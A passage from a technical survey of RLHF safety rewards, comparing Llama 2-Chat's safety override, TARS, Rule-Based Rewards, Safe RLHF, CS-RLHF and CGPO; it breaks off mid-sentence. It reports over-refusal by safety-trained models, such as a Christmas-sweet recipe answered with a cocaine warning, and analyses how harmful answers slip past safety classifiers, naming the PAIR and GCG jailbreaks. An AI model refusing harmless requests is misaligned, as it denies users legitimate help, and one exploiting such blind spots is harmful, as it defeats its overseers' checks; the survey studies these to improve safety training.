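$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts in its training set that might elicit unsafe answers. On those prompts, the safety score is the reward for every answer. On all other prompts, the reward is the helpfulness score, unless the safety score falls below 0.15, in which case the safety score replaces it. Because a high score here means a safe answer, raising the threshold catches more unsafe answers.

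Two further steps turn this number into the reward that PPO uses:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(r)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(r) = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.98 becomes 3.9 and 0.02 becomes −3.9. Whitening normally means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues considered whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. Neither the logit nor whitening changes the order of the answers. Because the safety score replaces the helpfulness score before whitening, flagged answers shift along with all the others. This avoids the problem that subtracting the average causes for a gate with a fixed zero.

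The KL weight $\beta$ was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. These weights are very small for a reward with a standard deviation of 1. By the odds formula for the trained policy, a reward one standard deviation higher would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{100}$ at $\beta=0.01$ if training reached the optimum. The length of the run must therefore have limited the policy's change more than the penalty did. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers in total, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

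### What a threshold of 0.15 lets through

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 45 per cent of the unsafe answers passed. The labels on Meta's safety data imply that about 44 per cent of the answers in it were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, 1,000 answers would include 440 unsafe ones. The classifier would flag 242 of these, along with about 30 safe answers. The other 198 unsafe answers would pass, making up more than a quarter of all the answers that passed.

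On tagged prompts, an unsafe answer that the threshold misses still receives its safety score as the reward. The Ponzi answer, with a safety score of 0.21, would receive a reward of 0.21 on a tagged prompt and 0.98 on an untagged one. The threshold's misses therefore matter only on untagged prompts, which include those that look harmless but draw a harmful answer and dangerous ones that Meta failed to tag. The 55 per cent figure comes from prompts written to provoke harm, so recall on ordinary prompts could be higher or lower.

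Touvron and colleagues also published several answers to a request for "spicy" comedy roast jokes, with both scores for each. The next table applies the reward rule to four of these answers. Its reward columns show the logit before whitening.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, including a joke about weight | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
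| Jokes about age, with a note not to hurt anyone | 0.18 | 0.66 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Refusal followed by milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on gentler humour | 0.93 | 0.38 | +2.6 | −0.5 |

When the prompt has no tag, the answer with the highest reward is the one whose safety score exceeds the threshold by 0.03. The jump in reward at the threshold can be much larger for a more helpful answer. If an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.98, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 would increase the reward from −1.8 to +3.9, but any further increase in the safety score would leave the reward unchanged.

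On a tagged prompt, the full refusal earns slightly more than the refusal with jokes, although the second gives the user something useful. The safety score can also favour refusals to harmless prompts. In another example, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, then invites her out for a slice. A prim refusal scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. Four of the five answers that accepted the invitation had lower safety scores than the refusal, so training would favour the refusal over those four if the prompt were tagged. If it were untagged, training would favour the four answers instead.

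Meta could have raised the threshold to 0.5, where the safety model caught about 90 per cent of unsafe answers, but one of the harmless pizza answers had a safety score of 0.44 and would have lost its helpfulness reward. A low threshold causes fewer of these false alarms in ordinary conversation and relies more on the tags for safety.

### When a flagged answer earns more than a safe one

An answer that fails the safety check can still earn a higher reward than one that passes. Suppose that, on an untagged prompt, one answer fails with a safety score of 0.14 and another passes and has a helpfulness score of 0.05. The first earns $\ln(0.14/0.86)$, about −1.8, and the second earns $\ln(0.05/0.95)$, about −2.9, so training favours the first. The two scores come from separately trained models, so 0.14 for safety is not necessarily better than 0.05 for helpfulness.

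A flagged answer can outrank a passed one only if the passed one is nearly useless. Flagged answers score below 0.15, or −1.7 after the logit, so any passed answer with a helpfulness score of 0.15 or more ranks above all of them. The refusal about the faulty cars, at 0.20, would narrowly outrank every flagged answer, but the pizza refusal, at 0.04, would not.

Unlike a gate to zero, the rule also ranks flagged answers by safety. After the logit step, a safety score of 0.02 becomes −3.9 and a score of 0.14 becomes −1.8. If the classifier flags everything the policy writes for a prompt, the override can still steer the policy towards less harmful answers. A gate to zero would have needed some adjustment to work with Meta's logit step, because the logit of zero is minus infinity.

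### New reward models for new outputs

Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. To keep its reward models up to date, Meta therefore gathered new comparisons before each new round of tuning, using answers from its latest chat models. It collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last.

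Meta also initialised both reward models from checkpoints of its chat models, so that they would share those models' knowledge. Without that knowledge, a reward model might give high scores to confident but false answers.

Refreshing the safety model gives annotators a chance to find harm that the previous version missed. If a round of training makes one kind of missed harm more common, examples should appear in the next batch, and the annotators can mark them as unsafe. This works only if the annotators write prompts that draw out the harm and recognise it in the responses. Meta also had more than 350 red-teamers try to make the models misbehave, and fed the resulting data back into training. However, Meta refreshed the safety model between rounds, so while PPO ran, the policy trained against the same version for hundreds of iterations.

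Touvron and colleagues used a more general reward model, trained on a range of public datasets, to check whether the rewards were drifting away from human preference. They reported that they had "not yet observed any such divergence" and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping. Three annotators also rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings rose with the reward scores for both helpfulness and safety. These checks would probably reveal a general loss of quality, but they are less likely to reveal a few harmful answers that receive high rewards. Such answers barely affect an average, and a second reward model may overrate them too.

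### Safety results and false refusals

In one test of safety training, Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of the model, one trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage and one without. The version trained with those prompts had higher safety scores overall and fewer answers with safety scores near zero, while its helpfulness scores were about the same. Meta's own reward models assigned the scores, so this test could not detect harm that the safety model missed.

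Another experiment varied the amount of safety data. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples, which gave six models. As the safety data increased, the average safety score improved markedly and the average helpfulness score held steady. But the models also refused more harmless requests:

| Test set | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
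|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

The borderline prompts sound dangerous but aren't. One was a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model responded with a warning about cocaine. On that set, the rise from 15 to 27 per cent means about 25 more refusals. Such a change can be hard to see in an average helpfulness score, since few ordinary prompts contain words like "crack" or "bomb".

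The false refusals were more likely caused by the training data than by the gate. Touvron and colleagues describe the experiment as varying the safety data in the reinforcement learning stage, but they trained all six models with their supervised fine-tuning recipe, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That recipe doesn't use the reward rule.

To test the finished models, Meta had three people rate each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of the other chat models tested. It did relatively worse on unqualified advice, which included requests such as "Provide a plan to make money in options". Tagging could easily miss prompts like that one. Touvron and colleagues attributed the weaker result partly to missing disclaimers in some answers and did not connect it to the tags.

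Red-teamers also found it harder to get unsafe answers from the models as development went on. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. On a standard test, the share of toxic answers from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6 per cent before chat training to 0.01 per cent after it.

None of these gains can be credited to the gate, because Touvron and colleagues did not train a version without the override, without the prompt tags, or with a weighted sum of the two scores, and they changed much else. They began with a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers. They also had the model answer dangerous prompts with an added instruction to be responsible, and kept each new answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original. They then trained the model to give the kept answers without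 the instruction.

Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with reinforcement learning. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, which generates several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest score. It added PPO after that. Touvron and colleagues describe the override as part of PPO. For rejection sampling, they say only that they scored the answers with the best reward model available at the time. *Llama 2*, a commentary published by Interconnects that July, interprets Meta's charts as showing a small further improvement from PPO. It also reports no sign that Meta would release the reward models or the preference data, which outsiders would need to repeat the training or look for the safety model's blind spot.

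### Llama 3 and training without a reward

Meta changed its method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training with rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO does not score new answers during training, so it has no step at which a safety score could replace a helpfulness score.

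A similar rule could still have operated in Llama 3's rejection sampling, where the developers generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says they chose it with "our reward model", in the singular, and does not mention switching between two scores at that step. This is weak evidence that Meta had dropped the override. Xu and colleagues at Meta returned to gating the same year, using several judges.

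*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a strict filter on programming examples that illustrates a general cost of vetoes. An earlier version of the model gave each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and the developers kept only answers with both points. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many answers to difficult prompts. The developers then had some of the hardest answers revised until they passed.

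### Prompt routing in TARS

Llama 2-Chat's safety tag is a form of prompt routing. A later recipe, TARS, from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, relies on routing alone. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering it. They used GRPO with groups of eight answers and a KL weight of 0.001.

The training set contained 2,000 prompts, and the source of each prompt determined its reward. Prompts from collections of harmful requests, or from automated attacks on the model, went to OpenAI's moderation service. This returns a harm score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as violence and harassment. If $m$ is the highest of these scores, the safety reward is

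$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1,\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All other prompts went to a general preference model.

The safety reward has a flat top, so every answer that scores below 0.1 receives the same reward. The developers intended this to leave the policy room to explore. It also means that a harmful answer the classifier misses receives no more reward than a refusal. Suppose the hypothetical lock prompt were assigned to the harmful group, and every answer that passed the classifier received a reward of 1 and every flagged answer received 0. With $\beta=0.1$, missed harmful answers would rise from 6 to 8.3 per cent of all answers, compared with 77 per cent under a gate on the helpfulness reward.

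A safe, helpful answer would earn no more than a refusal. If a user asked about Molotov cocktails, a bare apology or an irrelevant remark about cocktails would earn the maximum reward. This became a problem when the developers trained on harmful prompts alone. The reward soon reached its maximum, the model's answers got shorter, and it began to refuse harmless requests as well. Llama 2-Chat's safety model, by contrast, still scored some safe answers to tagged prompts higher than others, though it did not always favour the more useful one.

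The developers tried two remedies. The first, routing, mixed in harmless prompts with their own helpfulness reward. The second applied the general preference model to the harmful prompts too. They then plotted resistance to attacks against willingness to answer harmless questions. The two curves lay close together, and combining the remedies worked about equally well. Routing covered a wider range, which gave developers more control over the balance and let them reach higher safety if they accepted more refusals. In this comparison, it did not produce a clearly better result at the same balance.

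Llama 2-Chat's developers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 per cent. A larger share made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the trained model also did better than a comparison model that learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning and answers. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request, the trained model gave safe answers in 94 per cent of the cases where its reasoning ended properly, against 73 per cent for the comparison model. Under GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the figures were 93 and 83 per cent. The comparison supports reinforcement learning over imitation but does not test the routing, because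 the comparison model was trained without a reward.

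## Subtracting instead of vetoing: Rule-Based Rewards, Safe RLHF and their successors

Llama 2-Chat and TARS reward each answer with either a safety score or a helpfulness score. Other methods add a penalty to the reward, and the penalty's weight determines whether a harmful answer can still score higher than a safe one. OpenAI fitted its weights to example answers before reinforcement learning began, while a group at Peking University adjusted a single weight during training.

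### Checking small statements about an answer

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method, which started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons for harmless requests. When the right response was a refusal, this model did not separate perfect refusals from clumsy ones or from answers with forbidden content, so those distinctions had to come entirely from the safety score.

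A written policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns one of three responses to each kind of request. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for people at risk of self-harm, also acknowledges the user's feelings. The third response is a normal answer, for other requests such as classifying a hateful sentence. An automatic moderation model helps sort the prompts, so the method includes prompt routing.

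A second language model, the grader, judges each answer against a list of propositions, which are short true-or-false statements such as "the answer contains an apology", "the answer criticises the user" or "the answer complies with at least part of the request". The training code uses the grader's probabilities for "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely each proposition is to be true. Mu and colleagues chose narrow questions because language models answered them more accurately than they could rate an answer against a whole policy. The grader still had to be large. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, mean accuracy rose from 44 per cent for the smallest grader to 94 per cent for the largest.

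The total reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the helpfulness reward, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ its weight. Most features are the probabilities of single propositions. Five more combine propositions into classes, ranging from an ideal answer to one with disallowed content. There are about 20 features for each type of response. Weights can be positive or negative, so the rules can reward a good refusal as well as penalise harm.

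### Why fitted weights do part of a gate's work

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of several thousand prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, they wanted one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The written policy gives the correct ranking. For every pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the fitting procedure charges a loss of

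$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,b) - R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,a)\big).$$

The loss is zero only when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

The total in this loss includes the helpfulness reward, so the weights must be large enough to overcome it. Suppose the reward model gives a harmful answer 3 and a refusal 1, and the grader's probability of disallowed content is 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If this probability is the only feature, a weight of −3.33 puts the refusal ahead by 1, with totals of 0.83 for the refusal and −0.17 for the harmful answer. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the same lead would require a weight of −23.3. Fitting the weights therefore produces a penalty strong enough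 to rank these answers as a gate would, whatever scale the reward model uses.

Unlike a gate, it does so only for answers like those in the fitting data. During reinforcement learning, the policy might produce a harmful answer that the reward model scores at 6. With the same weight, its total is 2.83, well above the refusal's, even though the grader detects the harm. A gate would still remove the whole reward. The fit also minimises an average loss, so it can leave some pairs in the wrong order. Fitting the weight doesn't correct the grader's misses either, so if the grader gives the original harmful answer a probability of only 0.05, the total is again 2.83.

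Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand, with +1 for the ideal class, −1 for disallowed content and the other classes in between, and then tried weights ten times as large. With the larger weights, a medium-sized policy kept 98.6 per cent of its answers free of disallowed content but complied with only 87.7 per cent of safe requests. Fitted weights gave about 94 per cent on both measures. (The column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped, so the first two figures follow its text.) The fitted weights balanced the two measures better, though a developer who cared mainly about safety might prefer the larger weights.

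### Rules against human feedback

The main comparison used three policies about the size of GPT-4. One learned from helpfulness data alone, one from a reward model with added human safety comparisons, and one from the fitted rules. The first two columns below come from researchers who judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two figures. For 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the last column gives the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation model passed.

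| Training | No disallowed content (%) | Safe requests answered (%) | F1 | Passed on WildChat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 73.7 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
| Fitted rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.9 |

The fitted rules had the best F1 because they caused far fewer refusals than the human data, but they were not the safest option. On the WildChat prompts, about 4 per cent of answers failed the moderation check with the fitted rules, against 1 per cent with the human data, and Llama Guard, an independent classifier, gave nearly the same ratio. F1 also ranks the model with no safety training above the one trained on human safety data, so it depends on a particular judgement of how bad over-refusal is.

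The first version of the human baseline refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests had included a refusal as the bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as real help. Mu and colleagues added more bad refusals by hand and retrained the model, and the table shows this corrected version. The rules avoid the problem by penalising each unnecessary refusal directly. Adding them to the corrected human-trained reward model reduced over-refusal by 16 points on a medium-sized policy. A gate that checks only for harm could not have done this, because it never lowers the reward for a refusal. But Mu and colleagues did not train a policy with a gate, so the experiment cannot show which way of combining the scores is better.

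### Safe RLHF and the adjustable multiplier

Fitted weights stay the same throughout a training run, even if the policy becomes much safer or finds new ways to be harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the weight during training. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or harmful. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the labels. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The labels were essential for placing zero at the boundary between safe and harmful, as they had been for Meta's safety model. Without them, the cost model classified 55 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 96 per cent with them in the first round.

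Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average helpfulness reward with a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. Each answer then earns its helpfulness reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. With $\bar C$ for the recent average cost, $d$ for the limit and $\alpha$ for a step size, the multiplier changes by

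$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d).$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.08. If the average is 2 below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to 0.92. Because the update acts on the logarithm, $\lambda$ can become very small but never negative. The policy's loss is also divided by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier gives safety more weight relative to reward without making every update larger.

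The group ran three rounds of data collection and training on Alpaca-7B, a small model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before this training and 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human evaluators also found the model more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the later rounds also added red-teaming prompts and new preference data.

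A comparison with fixed weights gives better evidence for the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. Training also improved harmlessness much less when they replaced the cost model's output with that of an ordinary safety classifier.

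### A safe average with a harmful answer in it

A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose a batch contains two answers: a list of breakfast ideas, with a cost of −6, and instructions for making a poison, with a cost of +4. The average is −1. If the limit is zero, the batch satisfies the constraint and $\lambda$ falls, even though one of the two answers is harmful.

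The poison instructions still receive a penalty, but it may be too small. Suppose they have a helpfulness reward of 5 and a cost of 4, while a refusal to the same prompt has a helpfulness reward of 1 and a cost of −6. The combined reward is $5-4\lambda$ for the instructions and $1+6\lambda$ for the refusal, so the refusal has the higher reward only when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. If safe answers to other prompts bring $\lambda$ down to 0.3, the instructions get 3.8 and the refusal gets 2.8, so training on this prompt favours the harmful answer. A gate that flags any cost above zero would remove the instructions' helpfulness reward regardless of how the model answered other prompts.

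Dai and colleagues used a limit of zero in the first round and −3 in the next two. This batch would violate the stricter limit, since its average cost of −1 is above −3. But if the breakfast answer had a cost of −12, the average would be −4 and the batch would meet the limit. The low rate of harmful answers after three rounds suggests that such offsetting was not severe in practice, but the constraint does not prevent it.

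A gate doesn't stop the policy from generating a flagged answer either, but the reward for that answer doesn't depend on how safe the rest of the batch is.

### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit on average cost but change both the cost model and the multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$\bar R - \lambda\max(0,\; \bar C - d),$$

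where $\bar R$ is the average helpfulness reward and $\lambda$ stays fixed. Below the limit the penalty is zero, so a policy that is already safe enough gains nothing by becoming even more cautious. Above the limit, the full weight applies at once, whereas in Safe RLHF it has to build up over many steps.

The paper proves that, at the optimum, average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of a reward. If rewards can reach 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument requires $\lambda$ to be twice as large. Pandit and colleagues train with a smaller $\lambda$, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their model.

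"Certifiable" also refers to the average. In the two-answer example, the cost of −1 is below a limit of zero, so the penalty is zero and the poison instructions keep their full reward of 5. For this batch, that is worse than Safe RLHF with a positive $\lambda$. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not enforce safety for each answer, but argue that doing so in training would focus the optimisation on the worst violation and make it brittle.

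They do apply a per-answer version when the finished model is in use. The model writes several answers, and the system picks the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda\max(0, c-d)$, where $r$ and $c$ are that answer's own reward and cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen answer can exceed the limit by only a small amount. With ten candidates, more than 90 per cent of the answers were safe, compared with 60 per cent for Safe RLHF. This protection depends on the cost model being accurate and requires generating extra answers for every request.

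The new cost model learns from 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because another safe answer is safer. In a worked example, they conclude that five answers are enough to cause this error. But the calculation treats all ten comparisons among the five as if they involved the same two answers, whereas each answer appears in only four. The example shows that the error is possible but probably overstates how easily it occurs.

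They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted strongly to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a reply that advised a user to call a locksmith. It classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe. The new model classified 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714. These results are hard to reconcile with the 85 to 96 per cent accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, unless the two test sets differ greatly.

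In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 54.4 per cent for helpfulness and 59.5 per cent for harmlessness, with ties counted as half. The abstract rounds both to about 60 per cent. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the scores came from the same cost model used to train CS-RLHF. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, and leave separating their effects to future work. When they raised the fixed weight to 30, all the answers in their test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

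### Safety as a Budget: separate limits for harm and refusal

Limiting only harm can make a model refuse too much. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) sets one limit on harmful help and another on unnecessary refusals. The experiments use GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images.

The training data separates harmful from benign prompts. For an answer to a harmful prompt, a scorer gives the probability $p_h$ that it provides real help with the request. For an answer to a benign prompt, the scorer gives the probabilities $p_r$ that it refuses and $p_f$ that it is useful. The rewards are

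$$r = \begin{cases} (1-p_h) - \lambda_h\,p_h & \text{for a harmful prompt},\\ 0.65\,p_f + 0.35\,(1-p_r) - \lambda_r\,p_r & \text{for a benign prompt}.\end{cases}$$

Each multiplier follows its own limit, usually 0.10. If the measured rate of harmful help is 0.20, $\lambda_h$ rises by 0.05 per step.

The penalty uses the probability instead of a flag at a threshold, so an answer with a $p_h$ of 0.45 earns more than one with 0.90. Costs also stay between 0 and 1, so a safe answer can offset a harmful one only by lowering the average rate, not by being extraordinarily safe. A limit of 0.10 still permits some harmful answers by design, and the reward for each answer still depends on a multiplier set by the other answers.

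Han found two faults in the obvious version of this method. The first is that a scorer can rank answers well but give probabilities that are too high or too low on average. If the average is too high by $b$, a multiplier that settles holds the true rate $b$ below the limit. One open scorer overstated refusals by 0.16. With a limit of 0.10, the true refusal rate would have to be an impossible −0.06, so $\lambda_r$ kept rising even though a separate judge found that the model refused only about 2 per cent of benign requests. This pushed the policy to refuse less and weakened the limit on harm. When Han instead made another scorer's probabilities too low, the constraint became inactive, and the final rate of harmful answers was 12.2 per cent instead of 7.5.

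GRPO causes the second fault. On a harmful prompt, the reward simplifies to $1-(1+\lambda_h)p_h$. Suppose two answers have $p_h$ of 0.2 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when $\lambda_h$ is 0, and 0 and −2 when it is 4. GRPO standardises these rewards to advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, so raising the multiplier $\lambda_h$ has no effect.

Han corrects the first fault by calibrating the scorer's probabilities against the rates that a separate judge finds on a few hundred training answers. The penalties and multiplier updates use the calibrated probabilities, while the rest of the reward uses the original ones. To correct the second fault, the training code either leaves the advantages unscaled or standardises the reward and penalty separately before applying the multiplier. The results in the next table use separate standardisation and are averaged over three runs.

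| Training with the open scorer | Harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts (%) | Refusals of 100 benign prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO without limits | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Limits with the scorer's original probabilities | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Limits with calibrated probabilities | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The calibrated version reduced harm in every run, but refusals rose from 1.3 to 4.0 per cent on these 100 benign prompts. The abstract gives a rate of at most 2 per cent, measured on a larger set of 400. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0 per cent, but the model then refused 25 per cent of the same 100 prompts.

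In one set of runs with Jev as the scorer, tightening the harm limit from 0.20 to 0.10 and then 0.05 reduced harmful answers on held-out prompts from 12.0 to 7.6 and then 6.5 per cent. The run with the tightest limit had not yet met it when training ended. A fixed $\lambda_h$ of 2 did about as well as the middle limit, with 8.1 per cent harmful answers, but Han took that value from the peak of the adjustable run. A fixed $\lambda_h$ of 1.42, the final value in the same run, gave 12.0 per cent. The adjustable multiplier was therefore useful mainly for finding a suitable weight, and the weight of 2 did not work as well with the open scorer.

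### Graded scores and the harm they miss

An additive rule can reflect how harmful an answer is, while a gate that sets every harmful answer's reward to zero discards that information. If every answer in a GRPO group is harmful, Han's rule still gives the highest reward to the one with the lowest probability of harmful help, and OpenAI's rules to the one with the fewest faults, provided differences in the safety scores outweigh differences in helpfulness. This is useful early in training, when a policy may produce few safe answers. However, if a harmful answer is very helpful, its helpfulness score can still outweigh the penalty.

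None of this helps when the safety score misses the harm completely. Under OpenAI's rules and Safe RLHF, a harmful answer with a low safety penalty keeps its high helpfulness reward, as it would after passing a gate. Han's rule is less vulnerable to such misses on harmful prompts because it never rewards helpfulness on them, so a missed harmful answer earns about as much as a refusal, as in TARS.

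Another problem with an adjustable multiplier is that it responds only to the harm the scorer detects. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the scorer detects 80 per cent of harmful answers with no false alarms. When the measured rate meets the limit, the true rate is 12.5 per cent. If the policy then shifts towards harm that the scorer misses and the detection rate falls to 50 per cent, a measured rate of 10 per cent means that 20 per cent of answers are harmful. During the shift, the measured rate drops, so the multiplier falls and the penalty weakens even for harm the scorer can detect. A gate would still withhold the reward from answers in which the scorer detects harm.

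Calibration can correct the scorer's error on average if it stays accurate as the policy changes. Han fitted the map from scores to harm rates on answers from throughout an earlier training run, because the scorer's error on harm changed as the policy learned. In one calibrated run, the mapped rates stayed within 3 percentage points of the judge's labels from step 20 onwards. The judge itself caught an estimated 72 per cent of the answers that a human annotator considered harmful. Even a perfectly calibrated map gives the same value to every answer with the same score, so a harmful answer that the scorer can't tell from a safe one gets the same small penalty.

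## Gates against both harm and refusal: Meta's judges and Qwen's guard reward

A safety classifier rarely flags a refusal, so a gate against harm leaves a refusal with its full reward even when the request was harmless. How often the policy then refuses depends on what its other answers can earn. If the classifier flags every other answer on a topic, refusals earn the most reward, as in one version of the lock example. Xu and colleagues describe another cause of refusals in ordinary chat, where a reward model sometimes gives a high score to an answer that declines to help. The TARS developers found that training on the harm verdict alone can also lead to over-refusal.

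*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately builds an incentive to refuse into a reward for models that take both text and images. Refusals are detected by typical phrases. For prompts labeled "ambiguous", a refusal adds 2.0 to the reward and any other answer adds 0.5, whatever the image shows. A second version gives refusals −0.2 instead, so answering scores higher.

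Meta in 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen team in 2025 each kept the gate's veto on harm and added another on refusals.

### One update in Meta's algorithm

Meta's method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), uses rule-based and model-based judges. The rule-based judges run code against tests, compare the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or check whether the response follows a format instruction such as "two paragraphs". The model-based judges are language models that give a verdict on safety, factual accuracy or refusal. The training code compares the probabilities of the two verdict words and takes the more likely one, so the threshold is at even odds.

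For one type of prompt, an update has five steps:

1. The code draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes one or more answers to each.
2. Every judge assigned to that type of prompt checks every answer.
3. The code labels an answer "violated" if it fails any judge and "satisfied" if it passes them all.
4. A reward model scores the answers.
5. An optimiser makes satisfied answers with high scores more probable. Some versions also make violating answers less probable.

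The code repeats this for each type of prompt and combines the results into one policy update. Because an answer must pass every judge, adding a judge catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. If three judges each independently failed 5 per cent of good answers, the gate would withhold the reward from about 14 per cent of them.

### The reward for a violating answer

Xu and colleagues tried three optimisers. The one that uses a hard gate on the reward is Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG). It first compares the answer's raw score $r(x,y)$ with that of a baseline answer $\bar y$ to the same prompt:

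$$R_{\mathrm{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The baseline is either a good answer from an existing dataset or one that the starting model wrote before training. The comparison is necessary because a reward model learns to rank answers to the same prompt, so a raw score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. The gate then gives

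$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{calib}}(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a user asks how to "kill the lights", an example from Meta's refusal benchmark. A clear explanation scores 2 points above the baseline, a vague one matches it, and a refusal scores 1 point below. Their calibrated rewards are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27, but a refusal judge sets the refusal's reward to zero. CRPG subtracts the average reward before the update. If these three answers were the whole batch, the results would be +0.42, +0.04 and −0.46. Without the judge they would be +0.33, −0.05 and −0.28, so the judge makes training push harder against the refusal.

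The average covers the whole batch, not just the answers to one prompt. If every answer to a prompt fails, training still makes them all less likely because they score below the average, whereas GRPO would get no reward signal from that prompt.

CRPG also handles the distance from the reference model differently. It does not subtract a KL penalty but multiplies the gated reward by

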